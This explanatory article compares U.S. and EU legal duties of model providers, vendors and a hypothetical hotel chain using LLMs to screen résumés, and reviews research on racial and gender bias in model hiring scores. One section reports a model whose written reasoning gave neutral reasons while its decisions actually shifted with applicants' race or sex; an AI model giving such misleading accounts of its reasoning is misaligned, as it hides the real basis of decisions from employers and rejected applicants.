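Suppose a hotel chain needs front-desk staff in New York City, Denver, Los Angeles and Chicago, and receives 1,000 applications in each city. It wants a large language model to help choose 50 people to interview in each. The chain could buy a vendor's ranking product built on the model, build its own tool that sends résumés to the model provider, or let recruiters paste résumés into a chatbot. The same model would produce the scores in all three cases, but the companies involved would have different duties in each.

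### A vendor's ranking product

In the vendor's product, the model scores each résumé out of 100. Recruiters open the 50 highest-scoring applications in each city, and nobody reads the other 950. The scores alone reject those applicants, so the laws in all four places apply:

| | Model provider | Vendor | Hotel chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Nothing | Nothing, though it may commission an audit | A yearly bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates |
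| Colorado, from January 2027 | Documents and notice of updates, if it supplies the model for hiring and knows about the product | Documents and notice of updates | Notice, an explanation after each rejection, correction of errors and, where reasonable, human review |
| California | Probably nothing for this product, but perhaps a risk assessment of its training | Facts for the chain's risk assessment, and liability for discrimination if it is the chain's agent | Four years of records, a risk assessment, notice from January 2027, and liability for discrimination |
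| Illinois | Nothing under HB 3773 | Probably nothing under HB 3773 | Notice, no discriminatory effects and no use of zip codes as a proxy |

In Colorado, the provider's duties depend on whether it knows about the vendor's product, and providers can choose how much they learn about their customers. OpenAI required customers to register their applications until November 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). It now requires approval for services that give other companies direct access to its models, but not for products that only use a model internally. A vendor could therefore sell a hiring product to hundreds of employers without OpenAI reviewing it.

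### A tool the chain builds itself

The chain could also screen applicants without the vendor. One of its engineers would write the instructions, and a short program would send each résumé to the model through the provider's interface and put the score in a spreadsheet. Colorado's law exempts some spreadsheets, but not those that use large language models, so it would still apply.

The Colorado act does not treat a company as a developer if it builds a system for internal use and doesn't offer it to anyone else for consequential decisions. The chain would have a deployer's duties to applicants, but it would not have to write the documents the act requires from developers, and neither would the provider if it doesn't know about the tool.

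| | Model provider | Hotel chain |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Nothing | An audit, a published summary and notice, with no other employer's records to pool |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Documents only if it supplies the model for hiring and knows about the tool | Notice, explanations, correction and, where reasonable, human review |
| California | Possibly facts for the chain's risk assessment | Records that include any data used to customise the tool, a risk assessment, notice from January 2027, and liability for discrimination |
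| Illinois | Nothing under HB 3773 | Notice, no discriminatory effects and no use of zip codes as a proxy |

The New York audit would be harder for this tool than for the vendor's product, because the auditor of a new tool without pooled records would have to rely on test data. The engineer can also rewrite the tool's instructions in an afternoon, so the tool can change between the annual audits that New York requires.

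### A recruiter with a chatbot

Now suppose the chain has no official tool. A recruiter in each city pastes 20 résumés at a time into a chatbot and asks it to rank them. She reads all the résumés, looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview.

| | Model provider | Hotel chain |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Nothing | Nothing if the recruiter gives her own reading more weight than the ranking; otherwise an audit and notice |
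| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably nothing, unless it marketed, sold or licensed the chatbot for hiring | Notice, explanations, correction and, where reasonable, human review, if the ranking affects who gets an interview |
| California | Probably nothing | Four years of records and liability for discrimination, but no notice under the privacy rules if the recruiter's review is genuine |
| Illinois | Nothing under HB 3773 | Notice, no discriminatory effects and no use of zip codes as a proxy |

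The chain may not know it has these duties, because it may not know how its recruiters are screening applicants. If a recruiter in Los Angeles uses her personal account, the chain doesn't have the inputs and outputs that California requires it to keep. An auditor in New York would have trouble identifying what to test, since each recruiter writes her own instructions and may change them with every batch.

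Two of the four places require less when the recruiter also reads the résumés, but people often defer to software. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI system that preferred some races. Even when the system was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. A recruiter could therefore read all 20 résumés and still choose much the same people as the chatbot.

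### What the providers allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers use their models in hiring if a person takes part, but they expect different things of that person.

OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Employment is one of those areas, but the policy doesn't define review. It also bans evaluating people on their personal traits, which could rule out asking a model how loyal or cheerful an applicant seems.

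Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision", and gives employment as an example. Supervision may be a lower standard than review, because a manager who checks a sample of rejections each month arguably supervises the system without seeing most of the applications.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the developers' policies. It covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". Before an employer acts on a model's recommendation to do any of these, someone with relevant training or experience and the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it. The employer must also tell applicants that it used AI, though it doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. These requirements don't apply when the model only follows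 a fixed rule, such as checking for a licence, or produces an internal summary that isn't itself the recommendation.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 explained that the requirements applied only to "consumer-facing" output, not to business-to-business uses, so a vendor selling rankings to employers could have argued that it was exempt. The current policy applies to anyone who uses the model for a listed recommendation.

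The hotel chain's use of the vendor's product would probably break all three policies, because nobody reads the 950 rejected applications. The recruiter's use of the chatbot would comply with OpenAI's and Google's policies. It would also comply with Anthropic's if she was qualified to judge applicants and the chain told them about the AI.

These policies are private contracts, and a rejected applicant is not a party to them. Anthropic monitors use and may warn a customer or suspend its access, but it would struggle to detect this kind of violation. Its systems could show that a customer sent 1,000 résumés and asked for scores, but not whether anybody read the résumés afterwards.

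A recruiter who meets Anthropic's standard would probably also meet California's test for human involvement, because both require a real review and the authority to change the result. The chain would then owe applicants no notice or opt-out under California's privacy rules. Applicants might learn about the AI only because Anthropic's contract requires the chain to tell them.

### The ban Colorado requires

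Colorado excludes a chatbot from its definition of ADMT only if, among other things, it has a policy that "prohibits generated content to be used in a consequential decision". None of the three providers' policies appears to meet this condition, because each prohibits certain unreviewed decisions but allows reviewed ones. A provider could argue that prohibiting use in unreviewed decisions is enough, since the condition refers to *a* consequential decision. This argument is weak because Colorado's act also applies to decisions that a person makes with the software's help, and the policies allow generated content to be used in those. xAI's consumer terms, which forbid high-stakes *automated* decisions, may fall short for the same reason.

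If the exclusion doesn't apply, the chatbot can be covered ADMT when the Denver recruiter relies on its ranking, and the chain is a deployer. The provider still doesn't automatically owe the chain any documents, because that duty depends on how the provider marketed, sold or licensed the chatbot.

The attorney general could argue that Anthropic licenses its model for hiring, since its policy lists the ranking of candidates and sets conditions for it. Anthropic could answer that it licenses a general-purpose product and merely restricts one of its many uses. Anthropic's answer seems better unless its advertising or sales staff also promote the model for hiring. But Colorado's law also requires a developer to provide documents when it "becomes aware" that customers are using its system for consequential decisions in a way that fits the intended and contracted uses. A provider that has written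 rules for ranking candidates can't easily say that this is outside those uses.

Colorado has therefore given providers a reason to ban applicant screening rather than allow it with conditions, which could make applicants worse off. Anthropic's present policy requires employers to have a qualified person review each recommendation and to tell applicants about the AI. If Anthropic banned the use instead, some employers would stop, but others would carry on without any instructions from the provider on how to do it responsibly.

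### Documents that nobody has to write

A vendor that builds on a model needs to know the model's limitations before it can explain its own product's limitations to an employer. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rule on midstream developers would require the vendor to pass on the model provider's documents, but the vendor may have nothing to pass on if the provider had no duty to write any.

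The draft rule also applies only when the midstream developer supplies another developer, or a deployer that "further configures" the product before using it. The vendor must pass on the documents if the hotel chain writes its own scoring criteria, but could argue that the rule doesn't apply if the chain only switches the product on. An employer that can't configure a product still needs to understand its limitations just as much as one that can.

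When the provider counts as a developer, the August draft would require it to document the types of consequential decision for which the system is and isn't intended, and how to monitor the system's results in aggregate. Where appropriate, the provider would also have to explain how a deployer can determine the main factors behind a particular output. The provider could withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and would have to cite its legal authority for doing so.

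Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build on those models, whether or not the providers know what the companies will build. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The documentation includes the model's capabilities and limitations, its acceptable use policy, and the type and origin of its training data.

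A vendor in Berlin is therefore entitled to information that a vendor in Denver might never receive. A provider that sells in both places has already written this information down, so sharing it with American vendors would take little effort. But the EU doesn't require these documents to include the results of bias tests. Providers must record any methods they used to detect bias in their training data, but this record is for regulators.

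Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024, which failed, would have placed duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. The law the state enacted in 2026 requires employers to notify applicants but doesn't require bias testing. An employer that wants to test a tool built on a general-purpose model will have to get any information it needs from the vendor or provider by contract.

### Bias changes with the version

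A provider's documents could be more useful if the model's behaviour is stable. If a model treated women's résumés the same way for every job and with every prompt, one test by the provider would serve thousands of employers. Researchers have examined this by giving models résumés with the same or similar qualifications but different names, which signal the applicant's race and sex.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men with similar qualifications, white women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower.

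These differences are small but can matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted only scores of 80 or more, about 35% of all applicants would pass. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar white men, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher. If white men passed at 35%, the impact ratio for Black men compared with Black women would be about 0.92, well above the 0.8 needed to meet the four-fifths rule. A test by race alone would find even less, because the higher scores for Black women offset the lower ones for Black men, leaving an average gap of only 0.07 points between Black and white applicants.

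The group later tested four more models. Its own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores.

Newer models give a different picture. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, matched to real job postings. The two profiles in a pair were identical except for a name associated with Black or white Americans. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers ran a similar test for sex on 13 of the models. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that the model favoured white or male applicants:

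| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53 |

An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies found that human employers favoured white applicants by 1.6 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured them by slightly more. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training caused the reversal, but they didn't test this, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model.

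The case for retesting each version is stronger. Claude 3 Haiku approved about a quarter of all applicants. Its gap of 5.80 points implies rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of about 0.79. An employer that published this figure in New York would be reporting a ratio below four-fifths. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved applicants more often and had a much smaller gap, so its ratio would be about 0.99. An employer that switched from one model to the other would need a new test, even if it kept the same instructions.

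GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score out of 100, but men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The question format may not fully explain the difference, because the two groups also used different résumés and jobs, and perhaps different releases of the model. Still, a provider that ran only one of these tests could have warned employers that the model favoured one sex when, as they used it, it favoured the other.

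### Bias changes with the prompt and the job

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) deliberately changed the prompt. In their first, simple tests, the instructions warned the models not to discriminate, and the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no bias.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's careers page, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants over white ones by six to nine percentage points, even though the warning was still there. In Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Removing Meta's statements about diversity, which the researchers suspected were the cause, made little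 difference.

Further changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the researchers asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, the bias disappeared. It returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The hotel chain wants to interview the top 5%, so it might learn very little from a provider's test that didn't include such an instruction.

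The wording of the job advertisement can also affect how a model scores candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six small open-weight models on synthetic postings. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and cooperative language partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. The effect sizes were 0.31 for sex and 0.65 to 0.76 for race, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap.

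These effects are the opposite of those in Karvonen and Marks' experiment. One reason may be that Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's sex or race directly, which few real résumés do. They found that this label caused most of the effect. The advertisements in the test for sex also had different job titles, so the wording alone may not explain the result. In the test for race, each pair had the same title.

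Other experiments found that models' treatment of racial groups varied by occupation and by résumé. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants, particularly in information technology and business development, while Llama 3.3 70B penalised them most in finance. The gaps were larger for subjective criteria such as cultural fit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. A Claude model scored well-qualified candidates higher with any of these names than without one.

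Some products convert résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and look for the closest match, instead of prompting a model for a judgement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 audit of this method that found it favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

A provider's own test can therefore find a problem, and it can show whether a new version is better or worse than the old one on the same prompts. It can't show that the model will be fair in somebody else's product, so an employer still has to test the model with its own instructions, job advertisements and cut-off score.

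### Reasons the model doesn't give

A model's explanations may not reveal its bias to an employer. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either characteristic and gave neutral reasons for both decisions.

If the chain copied the model's explanation into a rejection letter to satisfy Colorado's draft rules, the letter could leave out the deciding factor. Comparing matched résumés is a better way to find out what affected the score.

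Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. College affiliation can also signal other things, such as prestige, so race may not explain the whole difference.

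The researchers had more success when they altered the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for prompts about white and Black people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

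v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the unit-length direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the average position is 4 for one group and −2 for the other, so the midpoint is 1. Activations at 3.5 and −1.5 both move to 1. The model then has much less information about race to use in its decision, while the rest of the activation stays the same.

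The researchers did the same for sex. This kept bias below 2.5 percentage points in all their tests, including the one with college affiliations. It also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for another.

The hotel chain couldn't make this change to a model it can reach only through the provider's interface, because the change requires access to the model's weights.

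### Open-weight models

If the provider has published the weights, the chain or its vendor can run the model on its own computers. Kitahara and Yamaguchi chose models small enough for consumer hardware. Whoever runs the model can inspect its activations and make the kind of change that Karvonen and Marks tested. They can also keep the same version for as long as they like, so the provider's updates would not make an audit result outdated.

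Providers of open-weight models usually can't see who downloads their models or what those people do with them, so they will rarely owe anyone documents under Colorado's law. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source models from its documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

An employer may also choose a small model because it is cheap to run, and small models can be more biased. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap among the 14 models. The gap for Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family, was not statistically significant. Open weights would give the chain more control than it has over a commercial model, but it would need someone with the skill to use it. The legal duties to applicants would be the same.

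### The case for duties on providers

Today, most of the duties fall on the employer. One argument for placing some on the provider is that a flaw in a popular model can affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose a woman applies to five hotels that each reject 60% of applicants. If the hotels decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they all use the same model with the same instructions and cut-off, the chance is 60%, because a low score at one hotel means a low score at the others.

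Using different models may not prevent this if their biases are similar. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines "systemic exclusion", the risk that an applicant loses out across models rather than with just one. In one of its tests, models rated single applicants from 1 to 10. For base models, which have had only their initial training, exclusion rates ranged from 0.4% to 0.9%, depending on the applicant's age. After the further training that companies use to turn base models into useful assistants, the rates ranged from 47% to 55%. The average shift in age bias was only 0.075 points. Each employer might consider such a small shift harmless, and only the providers can change how they do this further training.

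Providers can also detect differences that most employers can't. In An and colleagues' experiment, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely than white men to pass the cut-off. An employer would need about 18,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual level of statistical significance. The hotel chain has 4,000 applicants altogether, while a provider could generate enough matched résumés in a day.

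The main argument against duties on providers is that providers don't see how an employer uses the model or what happens afterwards. The provider doesn't know that the hotel chain interviews only 50 people, or which of them turn out to be good at the job. It therefore can't tell whether marking applicants down for gaps in employment is justified, which is often the central question in a disparate-impact case. The experiments strengthen this argument, because a company's description of its own culture can be enough to introduce a bias that the provider's tests didn't find.

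Holding providers liable for every employer's results could also have bad side effects. A provider's safest response would be to forbid the use of its model for hiring in its terms. It might also train the model to remove a disparity on one standard test and inadvertently create the opposite disparity elsewhere, as may already have happened between GPT-3.5-turbo and some later models. An employer that could blame the provider would have less reason to check its own pass rates.

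These are good arguments against making the provider responsible for each hiring decision. They are much weaker against requiring it to test a model across a range of jobs and prompts, publish the results, and warn customers before it changes or withdraws a version. The provider can do all of this without knowing anything about the hotel chain. Good results might give employers false confidence, so the provider would also have to explain that its tests don't replace a test of the finished product.

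The vendor is often best placed to run that test because it knows the exact instructions, sees the scores and may have enough customers to detect a modest gap. None of the four places requires the vendor to run it.
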